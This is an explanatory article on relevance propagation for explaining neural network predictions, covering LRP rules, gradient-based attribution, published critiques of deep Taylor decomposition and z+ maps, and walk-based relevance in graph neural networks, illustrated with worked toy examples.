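# How relevance propagation through graphs explains neural network predictions

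## Relevance scores, computation graphs and graph neural networks

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a number, which might be a score for the class "boat" or an estimate of a molecule's energy. Relevance propagation passes that number backward through the network, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share of it, called the part's relevance. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in 2015 to explain image classifiers. Later researchers extended it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and to networks that take a graph as input, where whole routes through the graph can receive shares.

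Such explanations are useful mainly because a network can reach right answers for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical tissue images, which carry artefacts unrelated to the disease. A model with little training data may learn to diagnose from these artefacts. A map of the pixels behind a diagnosis might reveal this, whereas high accuracy on more images of the same kind would not.

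### Explaining one prediction

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpreting a model from explaining a decision, which people often confuse. Interpreting a model means turning something abstract that it has learned, such as the class "boat", into something a person can look at, for instance by searching for the input that maximizes the boat score. Explaining a decision means finding the features of a particular input, such as one photograph, that contributed to the output. An image of an ideal boat does little to explain why the network only just classified a murky photograph as a boat. Relevance propagation explains decisions, so each explanation covers one prediction, and any claim about the model's general behavior needs many explanations.

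The function f to be explained usually takes inputs x₁, …, x_d and returns a single number. A classifier returns one number per class, so the user chooses which class to explain. Samek and colleagues interpret the chosen class's number as the amount of evidence for or against that class; the decision comes from comparing this number with a threshold or with the scores of the other classes.

An attribution is the set of scores that the inputs receive for one prediction. A positive score means the input pushed the output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. Heatmaps usually show positive scores in red and negative scores in blue. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a small network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. The attribution shows that a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the predicted strength, while a large quantity of blast furnace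 slag partly offset them.

Whether an input pushes a prediction up or down depends on the starting point it is measured from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Measured from (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and a standard method gives each input half the credit. Measured from (1, 0), the first input has not changed, so the second gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, likewise find no consensus on what a "correct" attribution would be. This doesn't make attributions arbitrary, but readers need to know the starting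 point and other assumptions behind a heatmap to interpret its scores.

### Neurons, and sending a score backward

A neuron is a small calculation. It receives numbers, called activations, from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For neuron k, with inputs from neurons j:

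a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k)

A neural network forms a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as arrows between them. In a feed-forward network, the arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path returns to its starting point and the graph is a directed acyclic graph. This is the network's computation graph, which represents the operations that turn its input into its output.

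A backward pass is possible because the graph has no cycles. The pass starts at the output and divides its score among the neurons that feed it, then divides each of their shares among the neurons that feed them, and so on. When the pass reaches a neuron, that neuron has already received its shares from every neuron above it, so one pass is enough. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where what enters each junction must leave it, so the same holds for the whole circuit. The corresponding requirement for relevance, called conservation, is that each layer's shares add up to the output score.

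A toy network shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden ReLU neurons without biases:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 3
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂) = 0
- output = 4h₁ + 5h₂ = 12

When we propagate the score backward, h₁ receives all 12 because h₂ contributed nothing. In the forward pass, h₁ received 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, for a total of 3. If we divide the 12 in the same proportions, x₁ gets 16 and x₂ gets −4. The share for x₁ is larger than the whole score because x₂ made a negative contribution. Dividing in proportion is only one possible propagation rule, and most of the technical debate about LRP is over which rule to use where.

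### Gradient times input

The gradient of f also leads to the same two numbers. It lists how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over paths in the computation graph. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of all the weights and all the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. In the toy network, every path through h₂ therefore contributes 0, and the gradient is 2·4 = 8 for x₁ and −1·4 = −4 for x₂. Multiplying each by the value of its input gives 16 and −4 again. This product, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, is called gradient × input.

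In a linear model, multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which total capital after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into a first investment plus 10 times the amount put into a second. The gradient consists of the two weights, 1.05 and 10, which show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment contributed more to the total despite its smaller weight, so explaining the total requires multiplying the gradient by the input.

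The same contrast holds for images. Montavon and colleagues point out that the gradient of a car detector shows what would make an image more or less a car, whereas people usually want to know what makes it a car. Gradient × input gives a feature a high score only if the feature is present and the output is sensitive to it.

In a linear model with no constant term, the contributions add up exactly to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient × input also has this property for deep ReLU networks without biases, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they state that it holds only when f is linear. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number t scales its output by t as well, so f(t·x) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t to 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). The argument fails for networks with biases. For example, a single neuron max(0,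 x − 1) with input 3 has output 2 and gradient 1, so gradient × input gives 3 instead of 2.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the attribution methods it surveys all get their interpretability from linear models in one way or another. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, on a linear model, any method that meets three common conditions must give the gradient times the difference between the input and a reference point (gradient × input). The conditions are that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference point, that an input the function ignores gets zero, and that the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of their scores. On a smooth curved model, such a method can differ from gradient × input by an amount limited by the model's greatest curvature, provided that small changes to the model produce only small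 changes in the scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau see this as a criticism of the three conditions, since any faults of gradient × input may carry over to every method that meets them. The result also suggests that methods are more likely to disagree on strongly curved models, where the limit is loose.

A relevance score can mislead even on a linear model, where the arithmetic is not in dispute. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. With s = 3 and d = 5, gradient × input gives 8 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. The score for x₂ is large even though x₂ carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe,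 Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that attribution methods that assign scores to suppressors, including LRP, cannot reliably check a model against expert knowledge. This seems right as a warning about how people read heatmaps. But the −5 also describes the calculation correctly, because setting x₂ to zero while leaving x₁ unchanged raises the output from 3 to 8. The mistake is to infer that an input is evidence about the world because it contributed to the score.

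### Graphs as input

So far "graph" has meant the network's own connections, but some networks also take a graph as input. An input graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix records which pairs share an edge.

A parser can represent a sentence as a tree whose nodes are words and whose edges link each word to the one it depends on grammatically. In a molecule's graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges represent covalent bonds or closeness in space. An image can be represented as a lattice in which each pixel is a node connected to the pixels around it.

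Somebody has to choose these edges. Both *Graph Data Modeling* (2025) and Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, use covalent bonds as the edges in molecules. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, studied SchNet, a chemistry network that uses distances between atoms, and connected only atoms within 2.5 ångströms of each other to keep the graph sparse. For movie-review sentences, they generated dependency trees instead of using the parse trees that came with the dataset, because explanations on the supplied trees were less informative. They therefore chose the model's input partly to get a readable explanation. The explanations run along edges, so they can only use the connections that somebody put in.

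A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, called features, and updates them over several rounds. H₀ is the table of starting features, with one row per node, and Λ is the adjacency matrix with self-connections, so each node also counts as its own neighbour. Round t has two steps.

- Aggregate: Z_t = Λ·H_{t−1}. Each node adds up the current features of its neighbours and itself.
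- Combine: a small neural network takes each node's row of Z_t and computes that node's row of H_t. The same small network serves every node.

After the last round, a readout function turns the final table into a prediction, often by averaging over the nodes and then applying a linear layer. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong et al., 2023) describes the same two steps and allows Λ to be a rescaled version of the matrix, which is common in practice. In the simplest widely used design, the graph convolutional network, the combine step applies one weight matrix and then a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

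In a graph of three nodes in a row, A–B–C, suppose A starts with the value 1 and the others with 0. For simplicity, this example omits the combine step. After one round, A and B hold 1 and C still holds 0. After two rounds, A and B hold 2 and C holds 1, so information from A has reached C, two edges away. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues note that, in general, three rounds bring in information from nodes three steps away. Each value is also the number of routes from A to that node, with one step per round and staying at a node counted as a step. After two rounds, C holds 1 because one route reaches it, through B. A holds 2 because one route stays at A throughout and another goes to B and back.

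### Data and wiring at once

An ordinary network receives its data at the first layer and transforms them using its weights. A GNN also uses the matrix Λ in every round. Λ is part of the input, since a different molecule has a different Λ, and it also determines which neurons connect to which. Because Λ appears once per round, the output depends on products of its entries, with one entry from each round.

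This complicates ordinary attribution. One can treat H₀ as the input and give each node a score, but Schnake and colleagues argue that such a score may reflect a node's importance only in the first layer. The score also doesn't distinguish a node that matters by itself from one that matters because of its connections. The difficulty is clear in one of their test problems, where a GNN has to tell apart two kinds of random 20-node graph, one with a few heavily connected nodes and one with the connections spread more evenly. Every node starts with the same single feature, the number 1, so all the information that distinguishes the graphs is in Λ. The network is right more than 95% of the time.

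The input graph is the data, which for paracetamol consists of twenty atoms and the links between them. The computation graph represents the computations the network performs on that data. In a SchNet with three rounds, it contains four copies of each atom, one for the starting features and one for the result of each round, and each copy represents 128 neurons. A link between two atoms appears in each of the three rounds, in both directions.

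Paracetamol contains a ring of six carbon atoms, so its input graph has a cycle. Its computation graph has no cycles, because each step around the ring also moves up a layer, so a path never returns to the same copy of an atom. A score can therefore be propagated backward through a GNN as it can through any feed-forward network. The sequence of atoms along each path it takes is a walk on the molecule.

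## Layer-wise relevance propagation: rules, justification and objections

The simplest LRP rule, used in the toy network above, divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions it received. Bach and colleagues proposed this rule and others in 2015, and later researchers added more. The rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions, and this difference can determine whether an input counts for or against a prediction. Researchers have tried to choose between the rules by deriving them from a theory and by testing whether the resulting maps respond to changes in the network. Neither approach has identified a correct rule, but the tests provide strong evidence against one popular rule.

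### Messages and conservation

If neuron j feeds neuron k, the message R_j←k is the part of k's relevance that k sends down to j. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write conservation as two equations:

- Σ_j R_j←k = R_k, so neuron k sends down exactly as much relevance as it has.
- R_j = Σ_k R_j←k, so neuron j's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives.

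The messages between two layers therefore sum to the total relevance of both the upper layer and the lower layer, which must be equal. The output neuron starts with relevance f(x), so the relevances of the inputs also sum to f(x).

Biases are an exception. LRP treats a bias as an extra neuron with activation 1, which receives a share of the relevance like any other neuron but has no neurons below it to pass that share to. In the earlier example of max(0, x − 1), the bias gets −1, which accounts for the difference between the input's 3 and the output of 2.

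Conservation is a weak requirement, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) illustrate in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* with two useless methods that satisfy it. One divides the output equally among an image's pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. Neither produces a negative score if the output is positive. Montavon and colleagues think it impossible to list every property that a meaningful heatmap should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

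### The basic rules

Let z_jk = a_j·w_jk be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. The sums over i below run over all neurons that feed k, including the bias.

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik)·R_k

In a ReLU network, this rule gives the same result as gradient × input, and Samek and colleagues show why. Suppose each neuron's relevance in the upper layer is its activation times some factor, R_k = a_k·c_k. For an active neuron, the denominator Σ_i z_ik equals a_k, so it cancels the a_k in R_k. This leaves R_j = a_j·c_j, where c_j is the sum of w_jk·c_k over the active neurons k. The factors therefore follow the chain rule for derivatives, and since the factor is 1 at the output, it is the gradient at the input.

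LRP-0 therefore shares the gradient's faults. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and tracked its score for "barbell". The gradient changed much more quickly than the score. This "shattered gradient" effect makes maps noisy in deep networks. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore recommends LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as a network's very top layers.

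LRP-ε adds a small term to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / (ε_k + Σ_i z_ik))·R_k

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by a number close to zero and produces huge shares of opposite sign. The extra term ε prevents this by absorbing some of the relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved. Neurons with weak or contradictory inputs lose the largest fraction of their relevance, and a large ε leaves only the strongest factors in the map. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommended LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the top of image classifiers and reported that it works well on text.

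LRP-γ, which Montavon and others introduced in 2019, gives extra weight to positive contributions. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, the rule is:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i(w_ik + γ·w⁺_ik))·R_k

Setting γ to 0 gives LRP-0. LRP-γ is meant for convolutional layers, whose neurons each respond to a small patch of the image or of the layer below. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that a stack of such layers is so nonlinear that each pixel's positive or negative effect is hard to separate. Favouring positive contributions credits a group of pixels together.

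The αβ rule handles the positive and negative contributions, z⁺ and z⁻, separately:

R_j = Σ_k (α·z⁺_jk / Σ_i z⁺_ik − β·z⁻_jk / Σ_i z⁻_ik)·R_k, with α − β = 1

The special case α = 1, β = 0, also called the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions. LRP-γ approaches this rule as γ grows. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggested the z⁺ rule as a default for unfamiliar ReLU networks because it has no parameter to set, but they noted that it tends to highlight too much in ordinary image classifiers.

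The first layer usually gets a separate rule because its inputs, such as pixel values, can be negative, which the z⁺ rule and LRP-γ don't allow for. Layers that multiply two neurons together also need their own rule. In an LSTM, a network for sequences, one neuron carries a signal and is multiplied by another that acts as a gate. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal, arguing that the gate only controls how much of it gets through. Attention in transformers raises a similar problem, since it also involves multiplying neurons.

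### One network, several explanations

Consider a network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3
- f = 2h₁ + h₂ = 5

The top layer has only positive weights, so LRP-0, LRP-γ and z⁺ all assign a relevance of 2 to h₁ and 3 to h₂. All three rules also pass h₂'s relevance back as 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, matching what each input contributed to h₂.

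The rules disagree only about h₁, which received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. LRP-0 divides its relevance of 2 in the ratio 2 to −1, which gives 4 and −2. LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution first, so the ratio is 4 to −1 and the messages are 2.67 and −0.67. The z⁺ rule gives everything to x₁. Adding the messages from h₂ gives these totals:

| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
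|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, same as gradient × input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Every row conserves relevance, but the relevance of x₂ is negative in the first row, zero in the second, and positive in the last two. Changing γ from 0.4 to 0.6 would change its sign.

The network's outputs support both signs for x₂'s score. If both inputs start at 0, setting x₁ to 2 first raises the output from 0 to 6, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 1, as in the LRP-0 row. Adding x₂ first instead raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x₁ then raises it by another 4. These two increases are the z⁺ scores. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each input's effect over the possible orders and give 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The rules won't match these orders so neatly in larger networks, but the example shows that a conserved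 score can still depend on an unstated comparison.

LRP-ε would not conserve total relevance. With LRP-0 in the top layer and LRP-ε below it, using an unusually large ε of 1, h₁ would pass on half of its relevance and h₂ three quarters. The inputs would receive 3.5 and −0.25, and the remaining 1.75 would be lost.

### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

Two other methods make the comparison explicit by asking the user for a reference input, such as a black or blurred image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference x̃ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

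R_i = (x_i − x̃_i)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so with zero as the reference the method gives the same scores as LRP-0. With biases, the scores can differ. For max(0, x − 1) with input 3, the slope is 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 2, which equals the full output, whereas LRP-0 gave the input a score of 3.

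DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) makes a single backward pass, like LRP. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes it as replacing slopes with finite differences, where the change in a neuron's output from the reference is divided by the change in its input. In the same example, this ratio is also 2/3. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but relevance can switch from one to the other when it passes through a negative weight.

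Integrated Gradients is much slower than LRP because it needs many gradients for each explanation. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, Integrated Gradients with 25 evaluations per image produced 5.8 explanations per second, while LRP produced 204.

### The deep Taylor justification

Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that the choice among the early LRP rules had been mainly heuristic, and tried to derive the rules instead. They started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and slopes at a nearby point. If the function is zero at that point x̃, called a root point, then

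f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i)

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. In their illustration, the input is a photograph of a building and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the pixels of the building differ between the two, so only they receive relevance.

Good root points are hard to find for a whole deep network. The search is slow and may fail, and the nearest one may be an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but changes the output drastically. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate small expansion for each neuron. Its argument rests on four premises:

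1. A neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive factor c_k, which stays roughly constant when the activations below change.
2. There is a root point near the actual activations at which the neuron's own activation falls to zero. Its values are ones the layer below could produce, which after a ReLU means no negative numbers.
3. The neuron's relevance changes linearly between the root point and the actual activations, so the first-order terms account for all of it.
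4. If each small expansion conserves relevance, the whole backward pass does too.

On this account, choosing a propagation rule means choosing the direction in which to look for a root point. The neuron h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) falls to zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has a whole line of candidates:

| Rule | Root point for h₁ | Shares of h₁ = 1 for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 |
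| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| w², a first-layer rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each share is a weight times the distance from the root point. Doubling the shares gives the messages in the earlier example, because h₁ has the factor c = 2. Samek, Arras and colleagues use the root point to explain why LRP-0 is noisy. The root point for LRP-0 is the origin, which is far from any real data and so brings irrelevant factors into the explanation, whereas LRP-γ uses a closer one.

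But a root point's closeness to the input doesn't determine what a score should mean. The w² rule uses the nearest root point, and it gives x₂ a positive share even though x₂ has a negative weight. That root point has a higher x₂ than the input, so the positive share reflects x₂ being below its root-point value.

### The critique of deep Taylor decomposition

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that the rules violate the conditions of the theorem behind them. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same region. These regions can be tiny because their number can grow exponentially with depth. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area where root points are allowed.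 The propagation rules don't ensure that root points lie inside that area.

Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would be a root point. The neuron max(0, x − 1) meets this requirement and is zero at the origin, but its slope there is also zero. A first-order expansion at the origin therefore gives an output of 0 for an input of 3, when the true output is 2.

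Sixt and Landgraf also computed the root points explicitly for a small random network with three layers of ten neurons. They drew 1,000 inputs and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input. The theory requires all the gradients to agree, but for LRP-γ with γ = 1, they agreed for only 38.70% of the root points. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a root point to be in the same region as the input, so the share that meets this requirement could be even lower. In 13.85% of cases, the network had the same output at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. The network was untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about practical models. But a single counterexample shows that the rules don't guarantee valid root points, and Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse.

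They also criticize the first premise. The factor c_k depends on everything the network does above neuron k, so it can't be constant in general. It could be constant locally if the root point stayed in the input's linear region, but the rules don't ensure this. Samek, Arras and colleagues defend the approximation by pointing out that each activation affects the factor only through two nested sums, which weaken its influence. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't bound the error.

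The theory has problems even without the approximation. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point. That brings back the noisy gradient the method was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their rate of change enters the relevance of the next layer down. Since the theory hardly restricts this movement, a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

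Sixt and Landgraf are right, then, that deep Taylor decomposition doesn't prove LRP maps correct. It is still useful for seeing what each rule compares the input with. A rule could also work well without a theorem behind it, but the evidence would have to come from tests.

### Why z⁺ maps forget the class

The most damaging evidence concerns the z⁺ rule. Propagating relevance through a layer multiplies a vector of relevance scores by a matrix, which has no negative entries under this rule. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as more of them are multiplied together. A rank-1 matrix has the form u·vᵀ, so multiplying it by any relevance vector r gives u·(vᵀr), which is the fixed vector u scaled by a single number. The upper layers and the chosen class then affect only that number, and software normally removes even this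 difference by rescaling heatmaps for display.

The layer from the worked example shows how quickly this can happen. Under z⁺, h₁ sends its relevance down in the shares (1, 0) and h₂ in the shares (2/3, 1/3). If a deeper network repeated this split at every layer, we could start one backward pass with one unit of relevance on the first neuron and another with one unit on the second. The gap between their scores for the first neuron would be 1 at the start, 1/3 after one layer, 1/9 after two and about 0.004 after five, by which point the two maps would look the same.

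Under LRP-0 the shares are (2, −1) and (2/3, 1/3), so each layer multiplies the gap by 4/3 instead, and after five layers it is about 4.2. The negative share prevents the two passes from converging. More generally, the result does not apply to LRP-0 because LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input, and the gradient's matrices contain negative entries.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using VGG-16 and a deeper classifier, ResNet-50. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including z⁺, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z⁺ maps explaining the same image as a Persian cat and as a King Charles spaniel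 were almost indistinguishable.

They also replaced the relevance at an upper layer with pairs of random vectors and propagated both vectors in each pair down. If the rule preserved information from above, the two results should have pointed in different directions. Instead, all the modified backpropagation methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, although the αβ rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in a network with only six layers, the median similarity for z⁺ was within one millionth of 1.

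DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it allows positive relevance to become negative and negative relevance to become positive. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by removing the exchange, after which DeepLIFT also converged. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has some negative entries but still converged, so their presence alone does not prevent convergence.

Many practitioners combine rules, for example LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16 this made the maps respond to changes in the upper layers, but mostly by making coarse areas of the image brighter or darker while the detail within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50 the combination didn't solve the problem.

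Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most images in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object. A map that outlines the cat looks like a good explanation of "cat", even if the method would produce the same outline for "spaniel". People can also easily blame the network for a strange map, since nobody knows what the correct one looks like.

### Randomising the network

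In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for such failures. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the original. A method whose maps hardly change can't be explaining what the network learned in the randomised layers. They reported that Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Sixt and colleagues extended the check to more methods and found that z⁺ and several others also failed, because their maps stayed similar even after convolutional layers were randomised.

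Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this check is a poor way to rank methods. They agree that changing a model's parameters should affect its explanations, but dispute that an explanation is better if it changes more.

One reason is that noisy maps score well on the check. Binder and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, unrelated random maps have close to the lowest possible expected similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score, and methods that inherit noise from the gradient benefit in the same way.

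Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give the grass no relevance before or after the randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, lakes and grass stayed irrelevant while outlines and facial features kept their relevance.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, if the weights are random, the weaker group has the larger positive total at most about 3% of the time.

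Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with many such connections. The maps barely changed, but the class scores also remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the model itself had changed little.

The randomisation check can also rank methods differently from tests that remove parts of the input. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP were better than gradient × input and Integrated Gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowered the prediction, but did worse on the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomising has any effect on the maps.

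This is a good argument against ranking methods by their similarity scores, but it doesn't answer the criticism of z⁺. Comparing maps for two classes involves no randomised parameters, so surviving features and skip connections can't explain why the maps are the same. Sixt and colleagues also used a model without randomised parameters when they propagated random vectors.

Sixt and Landgraf provide further evidence from a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Other researchers had found that z⁺ maps for this kind of model highlighted the objects the questions were about, and suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of model to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed visibly when the question changed, but not when they were computed for a wrong answer to the same question.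 The question enters partway through the network and affects which image features receive relevance, but the final choice between answers happens later. The maps could therefore show which object the question was about without showing why the model answered "sphere" rather than "cube".

### Which objections reach LRP-γ

LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and z⁺, so it shares some of the problems of each. The critique of deep Taylor decomposition applies to it directly, since the 38.70% figure comes from LRP-γ. The rank-1 theorem applies only in the limit, as γ grows and the rule turns into z⁺, because at a finite γ the rule can still produce negative messages.

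That doesn't make LRP-γ safe. In the repeated layer from the worked example, γ = 1 multiplies the gap between the two backward passes by 2/3 at each layer. About 13% of the gap is left after five layers, compared with 0.4% for z⁺, so the map still depends on where the relevance started, but less with depth. Sixt and colleagues' main experiments don't include LRP-γ, but they found convergence for α = 2, β = 1, which suggests that a few negative messages may not be enough to prevent it. The outcome probably depends on the size of γ and on how many layers use it. In their VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, which should preserve much more of the gap than a large γ throughout.

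Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest trying several combinations of rules and, where an objective measure of explanation quality exists, choosing the combination that scores best on it. This is more principled than choosing the most attractive map, but a good score on that measure is then no longer independent evidence that the method works.

A more direct precaution is to explain a second class for the same image and see whether the map changes. LRP is fast enough that this takes little extra time. The map also depends on which number the user explains. Samek and colleagues explained the raw score for "passenger car" on an image with a passenger car and a locomotive, and both vehicles received positive relevance. When they instead explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all the other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative, because evidence for a locomotive makes "passenger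 car" less likely.

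## Relevance of walks through a graph

Every LRP rule described so far gives each input one score. In a GNN, this usually means one score per node, which can miss most of what the network did with the graph. GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead scores walks through the graph.

### What node scores leave out

The chain A–B–C now has starting features 1, 0 and 2. Each node is also connected to itself, every weight is 1, and the network has two layers and no biases. In each layer, a node adds its neighbours' values to its own. ReLU has no effect because no value is negative. The readout sums the three final values, giving an output of 15.

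| Layer | Values of A, B, C | Relevance of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 2 | 5, 0, 10 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 9, 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4, 6, 5 | 4, 6, 5 |

Ordinary attribution gives only the first row of relevance scores. Five walks lead from A's starting feature to the output (A–A–A, A–A–B, A–B–A, A–B–B and A–B–C), and each adds 1, so A gets 5. Five walks also start at C, and each adds 2, so C gets 10. B gets 0 because its starting feature is 0.

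The zero is correct for B's starting feature but misleading about B's role in the output. Only the walks A–A–A and C–C–C avoid B, and together they contribute 3 of the output's 15. The walks that visit B contribute the other 12, and deleting B from the graph would lower the output from 15 to 3.

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, found a related problem when they applied LRP to graph networks. Edges receive no relevance if they have no features or all have the same ones, even though the presence of a connection is itself information. They proposed combining the relevance from intermediate layers, which corresponds to reading all three rows of the table. This reveals B, but not how the entries in the rows are linked. For example, the table doesn't show that B's 9 in the middle row consists of 3 from A and 6 from C.

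### Splitting the output among bags of edges

Schnake and colleagues start by treating the edges, and not the starting features, as the input to explain. In the chain, let a, b and c be the strengths of the self-connections of A, B and C, let p be the strength of the edge A–B, and let q be the strength of B–C. The output is then

f = a² + ap + bp + p² + 3pq + 2q² + 2bq + 2cq + 2c²

which is 15 when every strength is 1. Each term has two factors, one for each layer, and a network with T layers gives terms with T factors.

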